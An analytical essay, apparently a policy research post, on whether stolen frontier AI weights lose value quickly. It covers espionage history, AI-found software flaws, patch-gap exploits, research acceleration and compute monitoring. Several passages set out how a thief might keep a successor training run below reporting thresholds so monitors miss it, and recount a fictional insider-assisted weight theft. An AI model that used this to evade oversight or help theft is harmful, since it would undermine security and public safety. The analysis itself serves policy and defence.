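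The Soviet failure was less complete than this suggests. Gates (1985), then a deputy director of the CIA, sent out a US government white paper, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, which concluded that the Soviets had narrowed the Western lead in nearly every key technology, microelectronics above all. The Pentagon released it to argue for better protection of Western technology, so it had a reason to stress Soviet success. But Flamm also thinks the Soviet military got most of what it needed, though at great expense and while civilian industry went short. In the mid-1980s, American engineers found Soviet listening devices inside typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and were impressed by the chips in them.

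The numbers are better for East Germany, because its spies' database survived. The Stasi, the East German security ministry, had recorded nearly 190,000 pieces of scientific and technical information from some 3,000 informants in the West, with keywords for each. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the database to estimate what the spying was worth. They assigned about 152,000 of the items to 16 industries and tested whether industries that received more stolen information then gained on their West German counterparts in productivity, meaning output after allowing for the labour and capital used.

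Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) values the gain from spying at roughly €10 billion a year. Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality pieces of intelligence, and it was largest in industries whose technology was already close to West Germany's.

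Spies may have been sent to industries that were about to improve anyway. In their 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this by looking only at information from informants who were already in place at the start and, separately, at what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the main one. Glitz and Meyersson also checked the gap between West Germany and other Western countries, which never saw the information, and found that the spying had no effect on it.

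The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 2017 version put it much lower. West German productivity was on average 189% higher in 1989, and without espionage the gap would have been only 6.3 percentage points larger. Even in electronics, the spies' main target, two decades of successful theft left East Germany far behind. West German productivity there was 416% higher, and would have been 562% higher without espionage.

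Espionage also partly replaced research, since industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as saying that espionage is "a way to keep up," not a strategy for leading the world.

For AI, the important difference is D. A copier always lags by at least the time it takes to turn what it stole into a working product, and for chips that took years. In November 1986 the East German firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered material between May and September 1988, and the engineers still had to learn how to manufacture the chip. Suppose this process takes five years while the number of transistors on the best chips doubles every two. The copier's chips will then have less than a fifth as many transistors as the newest ones (2^2.5 ≈ 5.7), however often it steals.

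Stolen weights are already a finished product. A thief needs chips, software and perhaps a month of work to use them, so one who steals often can stay only months behind the developer. Copying still leaves the thief behind, but a lag of one month may not matter to them.

The old pattern fits stolen ideas better, because a thief has to train a model to benefit from them. It also fits the AI chips that a stolen model runs on, which are at least as hard to copy as the chips of the 1980s. The East German finding about industries near the frontier suggests that China, whose models trail the frontier by months, would benefit more from stolen ideas than a country with no serious AI developers.

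A state that came to rely on stolen models might also neglect its own research, as the Soviets did with computers. Its own models would then fall further behind, so it would gain more from each theft and lose more if it could no longer steal. Once the thefts stopped, it would have to rebuild its training programme while far behind, with large runs that monitors would have a good chance of detecting.

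## Whether a few months of advantage are enough for serious harm

The first objection, decisive misuse, does not depend on how fast other models improve. An attack has to get past a hospital's network security or a population's immunity, and neither gets stronger because a company releases a better model.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) asked Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, about the argument that stolen models soon go out of date. He answered that it depends on what the thief wants. He agreed that obsolescence matters if the worry is which countries will have the best models for economic growth, though he thought a theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise be. His main concern was that someone would use a model to do something terrible. If tests show that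 a model can be used this way, it still can be a few months later, when the developer has a better one.

Nevo's estimate that the advantage lasts years now looks too high for a country with its own AI industry, since it typically lasts three to nine months. His main point still holds, because it doesn't depend on the lag between models.

How long a stolen model stays dangerous depends on how fast the target's defences improve. As a made-up example, suppose the model can defeat defences rated up to 60 points, and the target's defences are rated 50. If they improve by 2 points a month, the danger lasts five months. If they improve by 0.2 points a month, it lasts more than four years. The frontier model's rating doesn't affect this calculation. Better models elsewhere reduce the danger only if someone uses them to improve the defences, and how well that works varies by field.

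### How quickly defenders repair what a model can find

The view that the danger fades is strongest for hacking, because defenders can use the same models as attackers, and once defenders have fixed a flaw everywhere, no attacker can exploit it.

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected other models to gain these abilities before long, perhaps in the hands of people who would not use them safely. So it kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to organisations that build or maintain critical software, among them Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. It warned that the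 defensive work might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June, roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 more organisations. Mozilla used the model to look for flaws in its Firefox browser, and its *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers don't yet know about.) The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees, assuming defenders can write fixes and get them to users quickly.

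That assumption has not held up well for open-source software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds in such software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in the ledger, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, the company had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

These figures make progress look slower than it was. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. The ledger doesn't show any repairs that Microsoft or Cisco quietly makes to its own products. Many of the findings are also unconfirmed. In October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates and had checked about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). But the 217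 fixes are less than 4% of even those 6,000.

Anthropic says the bottleneck is its human capacity to check findings. The software's maintainers then have to check the reports again, and some turn out to be invalid. VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from Anthropic's scanning service.

Someone who had stolen Mythos Preview in the spring could probably still find many of the real flaws on that list, because the model found them before and nobody has repaired them. Defenders have since gained access to newer models, but these mostly speed up the search, which was already the fastest step.

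### Attacks on flaws that already have a fix

The danger also continues after a fix is written, and for a short time the fix can make an attack easier. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before they send it to users, and an attacker can study it to learn where the flaw is. The time between publication and delivery is called the patch gap. Attackers used to need a lot of skill and time to exploit it.

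Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could build working attacks from published security fixes. They and their colleagues at Epoch AI gave it only information that was public when each new version of Firefox came out. GLM 5.3 produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack would have let an attacker read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours, and the fastest took 12 hours.

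The $1,000 is the cost of one more attack once everything is in place. The team had already spent more than $100,000 on research, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome and did not break into it. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the team reported it. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

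The study is relevant to stolen models because the attacks worked even though the defenders had the better AI. GLM 5.3 was months behind the frontier in hacking, while Mozilla had been using a frontier model on Firefox since the spring. A thief with a stolen model of the same age could presumably have done the same, and could try again with every new release. This part of the danger shrinks only when software makers deliver fixes sooner after publishing them. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which the researchers think might not be fast enough.

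Keeping source code secret gives limited protection. Anthropic found that its models could also work out how to attack closed-source software by studying fixes to it, a job that used to require scarce experts.

Most organisations are also much slower to fix flaws than browser makers. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites a survey by the telecoms company Verizon in which the median time companies took to repair critical flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025. It also quotes a researcher who saw an attacker build a working attack within nine hours of a flaw being announced. If 10,000 companies use a flawed product and half of those still exposed install the fix every 43 days, about 500 would remain exposed after six months. The true number might be higher, since the companies that wait longest often have the fewest technical staff.

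So far, though, nobody seems to have seen the widespread damage that these results might suggest. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights became public. This was despite weak safeguards, which Fasano and colleagues bypassed with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of attempts. VulnCheck also found evidence of attackers using flaws credited to Anthropic in only two of 442 officially catalogued cases. Criminals may be slow to change methods that already earn them money. But a month is a short time, and an intelligence service that used a stolen model for spying would try to hide it.

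The danger from a stolen model's hacking skills therefore probably fades slowly, over many months or years, and some of it returns with each new software fix. An old model is less useful against a browser that updates every week than against a factory that has never updated its control software.

### Why newer models don't by themselves reduce biological danger

The owner of a newer model can look for the software flaws that an older one would exploit and send fixes to millions of machines within days. Protecting people from a pathogen takes longer. A newer model might help scientists design a vaccine sooner, but they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it, and they may not know which pathogen to prepare for until an outbreak has begun.

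In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner discusses the idea that the best models can always defend against weaker ones, for example by developing vaccines against viruses engineered with an older model. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but she would make it one part of a wider effort. Much of that effort involves no AI, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, better systems for detecting outbreaks, stocks of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against many strains. Toner says she is no expert in biosecurity and offers these as a sketch. Governments would have to pay for such measures and build them up over years, whatever happens at the AI frontier.

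A group with a stolen model would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to make a weapon, and it is uncertain how much a current model would improve its chances. But if the chance of success is real, it stays much the same from year to year until someone improves the defences. One success could cause a catastrophe, whereas most cyberattacks do damage that people can repair.

### How theft shortens the time to prepare

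Toner proposes using the delay before others catch up with the frontier. A government that wants to know how close anyone is to human-level AI can concentrate on the few largest models, but one that fears a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to worry about every model that has it. The number of such models grows each year as the cost of reproducing the ability falls. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. Toner therefore expects that any attempt to keep a dangerous ability scarce indefinitely would become increasingly intrusive and still fail.

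Governments can use the *adaptation buffer*, the time between when a capability first appears in frontier models and when it becomes widespread. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that such preparation is needed alongside efforts to limit what AI can do.

Project Glasswing is a real example of using a buffer. Its partners had almost five months between its start on 7 April 2026 and about the end of August, by which time the weights of GLM-5.3 were public. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building attacks.

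A theft ends the buffer early for the thief but not for anyone else. The table shows the effect some hypothetical thefts would have had in this case. It assumes that the thief needs a month to set up the stolen model, that GLM-5.3 is as good at hacking as the stolen models, and that people can use GLM-5.3 as soon as they download it.

| What the thief steals | When the thief can use it | Head start for defenders | Thief's lead over users of GLM-5.3 |
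|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | End of August, by downloading GLM-5.3 | Nearly 5 months | None |
| Claude Fable 5, on its release in early June | Early July | 3 months | Just under 2 months |
| Mythos Preview, on the day Glasswing began | 7 May | 1 month | Nearly 4 months |
| Mythos Preview, when Anthropic's staff first had it | 24 March | None | 5 months |

In the last row, the thief has the model ready two weeks before the project officially starts, although some partners had begun using it a few weeks early. GLM-5.3 is probably somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview, so the true lead would be a little longer.

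If nobody noticed the theft, the defenders would not know that they had lost their head start. They would keep planning for when open-weight models catch up, and might schedule a repair for the summer even though they needed it in March.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of a capability for a limited time, as better protection of weights does. The other is to forecast dangerous abilities sooner. Training-run monitoring can help with this even if it can't stop a thief, and a government can start preparing during the run, before anyone could steal the finished model.

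She does not promise that preparation will succeed. If AI advances very fast, governments might face several new threats within a few years, along with economic disruption and political conflict. The necessary changes might also be too hard to make in time.

### Whether a state thief could gain a decisive advantage

Misuse by a group with a pathogen is decisive if no later event can undo it. In the rivalry between states, "decisive" usually refers to a *decisive strategic advantage*, a position in which one state greatly outmatches its rivals militarily. It is very doubtful that a stolen model could provide one.

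Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews the arguments for and against MAIM, the doctrine of deterrence by sabotage. He notes that a country's advantage depends on how far its AI capabilities exceed its rivals', because there is no threshold at which superintelligence (AI far better than humans at everything that matters strategically) makes its owner supreme. If the United States reached superintelligence a week before China, that week alone would make little difference.

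A state that only steals models can stay close behind its victim but can't pull ahead. It could still gain a large lead over countries that have neither strong AI companies nor good spies, which is serious for those countries. To overtake the victim, the state would have to do more than steal, such as using the stolen model to speed up its own AI research.

Even a large AI advantage might not settle a conflict between nuclear powers. One argument Delaney collects is that an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's entire nuclear arsenal. States can keep their command systems disconnected from all outside networks, and an attempt to block all the missiles at once would probably miss some, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation. If disabling an arsenal is hard for a superintelligence, it is far beyond the ability of a state whose stolen model is six months ahead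 of its own companies' models.

Theft may even prevent a decisive advantage, namely the victim's. Delaney points out that if the weaker side can keep stealing weights deep into a period of very rapid AI progress, it may never face a large gap, and then has no need to attack the leader's data centres. He puts rough probabilities on three steps, with the United States in the lead:

- China comes to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
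- China then responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down and does not risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its proponents describe. If China's confidence in its spies halved the second probability, the chance would fall to about 13%. Someone who fears a war over data centres could welcome this, but someone who relies on MAIM to slow the race should not, because the leader would keep advancing while the follower copied its models.

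Delaney also gives the main reason to doubt that theft keeps rivals level: China has less computing power, so it might not be competitive even with the same models. If the victim's chips can run 100,000 copies of a model and the thief's can run 10,000, the thief has equally good automated workers but a tenth as many.

Delaney observes that supporters of MAIM might prefer that AI companies not adopt the very highest level of security, so that rivals can see what the companies are doing and sabotage them without resorting to missiles. Weaker security would also make the weights easier to steal. A rival state that stole them would risk losing its cities and leaders if it attacked, but a group that obtained them from a careless or corrupt official in that state might not face that risk.

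### If open-weight models reach the same level anyway

Defenders of monitoring can still object that the danger would arrive even without theft. If open-weight models match the stolen model within months, anyone can then do what the thief can, so the theft is responsible only for the danger in the months before that.

The objection is strong when the thief is just one more possible attacker. Suppose 1,000 dangerous groups would download an open-weight model as soon as it appeared, and one similar group stole an equally good model five months earlier. The theft adds five group-months of danger. Open availability adds 1,000 group-months every month, so it adds as much danger as the theft in less than four hours. The theft would be as bad as one month of open availability only if the thief were 200 times as dangerous as the average group that downloads the model.

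A shortage of skilled operators may well limit how many organisations an intelligence service can break into. Nevo describes the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers hid a backdoor in a software company's updates, which 18,000 organisations installed. They then broke further into about 200 of these, including the Pentagon and Microsoft, with a human operator controlling every intrusion. They had access for around 14 months before anyone caught them. If a shortage of operators was part of the reason they broke further into only about 1% of the organisations they could reach, a stolen model might have let them break into many more.

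The 14 months also matter because a service with a five-month lead could use it to get into networks and then stay there long after everyone else had an equally good model. It would also be working in the months when defenders had repaired the least.

On the other hand, a major intelligence service needs the help less than most attackers. Nevo notes that China requires researchers to report software flaws to the government, which passes them to its own hackers, so the government probably already has dozens or hundreds of unpublished flaws. For such a service, a stolen model would mainly add speed and scale. An amateur group would gain far more from the model but is much less likely to be able to steal it.

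The added danger is much greater if the thief publishes the weights or loses control of them. All 1,000 groups in the example would then have the model five months early, adding 5,000 group-months of danger, compared with five if one group stole the model and kept it secret.

The objection also depends on someone releasing an open-weight model with the dangerous ability. This has happened with hacking. With biology, governments may still persuade developers to withhold such models or to remove the relevant knowledge before releasing them. If they succeed, the thief's advantage has no fixed end, because the stolen model, however old, would still have an ability that no open-weight model has.

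## Using the stolen model to speed up AI research

A thief who uses a stolen model for AI research keeps the results after the model goes out of date. For example, a training method that the thief discovers with the model's help still makes the thief's next model better.

How much the thief gains depends on what the model can do. In 2024, GPT-4's weights would have done little for a rival state that lacked OpenAI's methods, because GPT-4 could do very little of an AI researcher's job. The weights of a model that could do the whole job would help far more. A state that had been well behind could use thousands of copies for its own research and might catch up with the leader.

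Banerjee's hypothetical model, which speeds up research fivefold, lies between these two. Banerjee adds that an unreleased model may be less worth stealing if it doesn't speed up research. He also notes that the thief might learn the developer's secret methods just by asking the model, if the developer had trained it on internal documents.

### Working out the gain

Suppose the stolen model has a research multiplier of m and the advantage period lasts w months. In that time the thief does m × w months' worth of research at the ordinary pace, instead of w. The difference is

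**gain = (m − 1) × w**

The table uses an advantage period of six months, which is the lead a state gains by stealing the newest released model when its own models are seven months behind.

| Research multiplier | Research done in six months | Gain | How much sooner the thief gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7.2 months' worth | 1.2 months' worth | 1 month |
| 2 | 12 months' worth | 6 months' worth | 3 months |
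| 5 | 30 months' worth | 24 months' worth | 4.8 months |

The last column is in calendar time. Without the theft, the state would have had its own equally good model after the six-month advantage period, and would then have worked at the same faster pace. At a multiplier of 5, it would have done the missing 24 months of research in 4.8 months. The theft therefore brings the state's programme forward by less than the advantage period, however large the multiplier.

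This strengthens the case for monitoring, but less than it seems to. When research goes five times as fast, a 4.8-month lead is equivalent to a two-year lead today.

The formula also assumes that the thief would otherwise have had no AI help. If open-weight models already make research 1.5 times as fast and the stolen model makes it twice as fast, the stolen model adds only (2 − 1.5) × 6 = 3 months' worth of research over six months.

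### What AI agents do in OpenAI's research

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own measurements, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work by mid-August. Before June, the humans had been working more hours in total than the agents.

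A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often the agents succeed. In October they completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code that serves models to users.

The researchers use these agents heavily. The median researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day at list prices in mid-August, and $2,400 worth by the November report. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users used up to $23,000 worth a day.

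Chinese models lag American ones by an average of seven months, the same as the time between March and October. If OpenAI's experience is typical, a state that replaced its own models with stolen ones might have its agents complete twice as many of these tasks. But some of OpenAI's improvement probably came from better software around the models and from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

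Task success is a poor guide to the overall speed of research. Suppose all research consisted of equally long tasks, and agents did 46% of them instantly while people did the rest at their usual pace. Research would then go 1 / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 1.85 times as fast as without agents. With March's 23%, it would go 1.30 times as fast. Six months at the higher speed instead of the lower one would therefore add (1.85 − 1.30) × 6 ≈ 3.3 months' worth of research at the usual pace.

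The simple calculation leaves out some features of real research. People choose which tasks to give the agents, presumably favouring those the agents can do, and must check the results. OpenAI's September report says that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and that agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and to become the main limit on progress. The agents may also do useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for, which would make the calculation's result too low.

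### Estimates of the overall speed

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has made the most thorough outside estimate. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

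Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller for messier work.

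The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, which also speeds up progress. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. This matters for theft because a thief gets the model but not the extra chips.

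These figures describe how fast models improve, which depends on better methods and on more computing power for training. Faster AI research speeds up only the improvement in methods. If each normally supplies half of the progress, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. On that assumption, the research multipliers at Anthropic are as follows.

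| Estimate | Overall speed | AI's share of the acceleration | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 80% | 2.4 |
| METR's estimate with other developers' models | 1.4 | 80% | 1.6 |
| METR's main estimate with Tadepalli's adjustment | 1.9 | Below 50% | Below 1.9 |

A multiplier of about 2 is therefore a reasonable guess for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, though the evidence is consistent with a much lower one. A few months earlier, most outsiders would have guessed lower. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected overall progress to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026.

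Mowshowitz also observes that the acceleration is clear only when internal models are included along with public ones. A thief who wants help with research would therefore do better to steal an unreleased model. In the earlier table, a state that stole an unreleased model three months ahead of the public ones had an advantage period of nine months. At a multiplier of 2, that period is worth nine months of research, compared with six for the newest released model.

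### Why ten times the labour doesn't give ten times the speed

Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. A common way to model this is to suppose that the speed of progress varies as

labour^a × compute^(1−a),

where labour includes the work of AI systems and compute means the chips available for experiments. If a is 0.4, ten times the labour with the same number of chips makes progress only 2.5 times as fast (10^0.4). The exponents are illustrative. Nobody has measured them reliably, and the answer depends on them quite a lot.

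| Increase in labour | Speed if a = 0.4 | Speed if a = 0.5 | Speed if a = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 100 times | 6.3 | 10 | 12.6 |

Tadepalli takes the value of 0.55 from a model by Greenblatt. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) uses 0.5 and works backwards from METR's finding. She estimates that for overall progress to double, methods must improve two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labour. She then raises her guess to about ten times the labour, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

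She finds that her answer fits informal claims by Anthropic's staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. These claims are weak support for her answer. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at judging how much AI helps them.

How much security a developer needs also depends on the difference between multiplying research labour and speeding up progress. If a model made research ten times as fast, a thief who had it for only two months would gain an extra 18 months of progress. The developer would then have good reason to want protection against a major state's most determined attack, which might involve 1,000 specialists and a budget of up to $1 billion. If the model multiplied labour by ten but made progress only 2.5 times as fast,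 the thief would gain three extra months. That is still a lot to lose, and some security specialists doubt that anyone could protect a file in daily use against a state attack of that scale for two years.

### How far chips limit the thief

Researchers disagree about how soon a shortage of chips will slow AI-driven research. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, which increases total research effort and so produces better models. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson argues that METR's result rules out the strongest claims about a chip shortage, since extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without a matching acceleration in computing. He still finds it plausible that chips will become the limit a little later. Some improvements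 may also work only in larger models, in which case research would slow whenever training runs stopped growing.

In its April essay on companies with little computing power, Epoch AI puts more weight on chips. Most of the computing that AI developers pay for goes to experiments, and some inventions, such as the transformer, bring larger savings in larger training runs. Epoch AI therefore expects developers with more chips to find new methods at least as fast as those with fewer. It thought AI's help with research at the time was perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. It expected that to change within a few years, but METR's figures suggest that it changed within months.

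Forethought and Epoch AI mostly answer different questions. Davidson asks whether one developer can keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips, while Epoch asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips can keep up. Both may be right, in which case a stolen model would speed up the thief's research a good deal without making it as fast as the victim's.

OpenAI's September report gives some evidence that chips are already scarce. In August, the company restricted work on a model called Astra for security reasons, and the number of chips used for one kind of training experiment on Astra fell by 59% in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments to run.

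A thief also needs chips to run copies of the stolen model. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, or $48 a day, OpenAI's median researcher, at $2,400 a day, uses the equivalent of 50 H100s, and 1,000 such researchers would use 50,000. The true number is lower because list prices include a profit margin, but it is still far more than the two servers on which a criminal group could run a single copy. This means that mainly states and large companies could use a stolen model to speed up their research.

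Even a state with a large AI industry would have fewer chips than its victim. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Suppose the victim's copies of the model do nine times as much research as its staff, which raises its total labour to ten times what it was. A thief with as many researchers but a tenth of the chips for running copies would have 1.9 times its old labour. If a, the exponent on labour, is 0.5, the victim's research goes 3.2 times as fast as before and the thief's goes 1.4 times as fast. Over six months, the thief gains a little over two months of research at its old pace.

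A government could improve on this by pooling its companies' chips. If the thief had half as many chips as the victim, it would have 5.5 times as much labour as before, and its research would go 2.3 times as fast. Over six months, the gain would rise to eight extra months of research at the old pace. The thief would still be slower than the victim, which has the same model and will probably have a better one soon.

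### The theft in the scenario *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a theft might go, in a fictional scenario meant as a forecast. Its numbers are informed guesses. In it, an American company called OpenBrain leads the field. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its best company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain.

In the fictional scenario "AI 2027", Chinese spies can steal OpenBrain's research secrets fairly easily by 2026, but the weights are harder to take. China's leaders expect only one chance to steal them, because OpenBrain will probably detect the theft and tighten its security. They could steal the current model, Agent-1, and speed up their research by nearly 50%, or wait for a better model and risk being unable to break in.

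Under the gain formula, a thief could do better by waiting. If the advantage lasts six months either way, a multiplier of 1.5 is worth three months of research and a multiplier of 3 is worth 12. Waiting then has the higher expected gain if the later theft has more than a one-in-four chance of success. Even if the thief gets only one chance, as the obsolescence argument assumes, it can save that chance for a model that is good at research.

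In the scenario, China waits until February 2027 to steal a model. By January, OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and keeps it for internal use. In February, Chinese agents use an insider's credentials to copy the weights in fragments from about 25 servers in less than two hours. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects the theft too late to stop it.

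In the story, the American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. The attacks do little damage because China has already gathered 40% of its AI computing power at one site, cut off from outside networks. MAIM relies on this kind of sabotage.

A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3 and runs 200,000 copies of it, which together do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. But algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments and other bottlenecks limit it.

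Agent-2 is therefore behind the frontier within about a month, as premise 2 would predict, but it remains very useful to China. OpenBrain makes four months' worth of progress every month, and DeepCent can make up to three with the stolen model, so the gap grows by at least one month's worth each month. If DeepCent had no AI help, the gap would grow by three months' worth each month.

Cotra estimates that methods at Anthropic were improving two to three times as fast in October 2026, which is close to the threefold speed-up that the scenario gives Agent-2 in January 2027. Mowshowitz thinks events are several months ahead of the scenario, but nobody has reported a theft like the one it describes.

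### The training run at the end

A thief who wants a new generation of model still has to train it, but faster research lets them do so sooner and with a smaller training run.

At the rate used earlier, a year of ordinary progress cuts the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three. A gain of g months therefore cuts it by a factor of 3^(g/12), on top of the normal improvement that monitors can plan for. The table is for a successor that would normally need 10^27 FLOP and a thief who has six months.

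| Research multiplier | Gain | Size of the successor's run | H100s needed to finish in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 |
| 2 | 6 months' worth | 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 185,000 |
| 5 | 24 months' worth | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 36,000 |
| 10 | 54 months' worth | 7 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,300 |

At a multiplier of 2, the run would be only slightly harder for monitors to find than before. At 5, the run is just above the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law, and it drops below that at about 5.2. At 10, it is also below the EU's threshold, and a thief could hide it among the ordinary work of a medium-sized data centre. The last row is the least certain because it assumes five years of research can be done in six months, even though ideas get harder to find and some tests can't be sped up.

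Timing becomes a problem at a lower multiplier. Suppose a successor normally takes six months of research and a three-month training run, and AI help shortens only the research. At a multiplier of 2, the thief starts the run after three months and finishes it after six, just as the stolen model loses its advantage. A monitoring agency that expected six months before the run would have only three.

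A slow response also lets the thief make more progress when research is fast. If monitors take four months to notice a suspicious project, investigate it and act, a thief with a multiplier of 5 does 20 months' worth of research in that time.

The obsolescence argument therefore weakens in two stages. If the advantage period is six months, a thief with a research multiplier of about 2 can have a successor ready when the stolen model goes out of date, so the model's ageing offers little reassurance. Monitors could still stop that successor. At a multiplier of about 5, the successor's training run becomes too small for reporting thresholds like California's, and the argument fails completely for regimes that rely on them. A longer advantage period lowers the multiplier needed to stay below those thresholds, to only about 2.9 for a thief who took an unreleased model and had 13 months.

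On current estimates, Anthropic is near the first of these levels. A thief with fewer chips would probably still be below it, and well below the second. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make overall progress two to three times as fast, even if the feedback loop did not keep accelerating. If methods supply half of ordinary progress, this corresponds to a research multiplier of 3 to 5, which would bring a well-equipped thief close to the second level. This could happen soon, as METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already passed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research in July.

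Monitors could respond by watching more than the largest training runs. A thief who speeds up research with a stolen model needs tens of thousands of chips to run the copies and test their ideas, even if no single experiment comes near a threshold. Tadepalli thinks the importance of experiments is a reason for rules that limit the computing used for research. Inspectors who accounted for all of a developer's chips could enforce such a rule, and might notice the research programme before the final training run began. But they would have to distinguish the research from ordinary commercial use, which is extensive in a state with a large AI industry.
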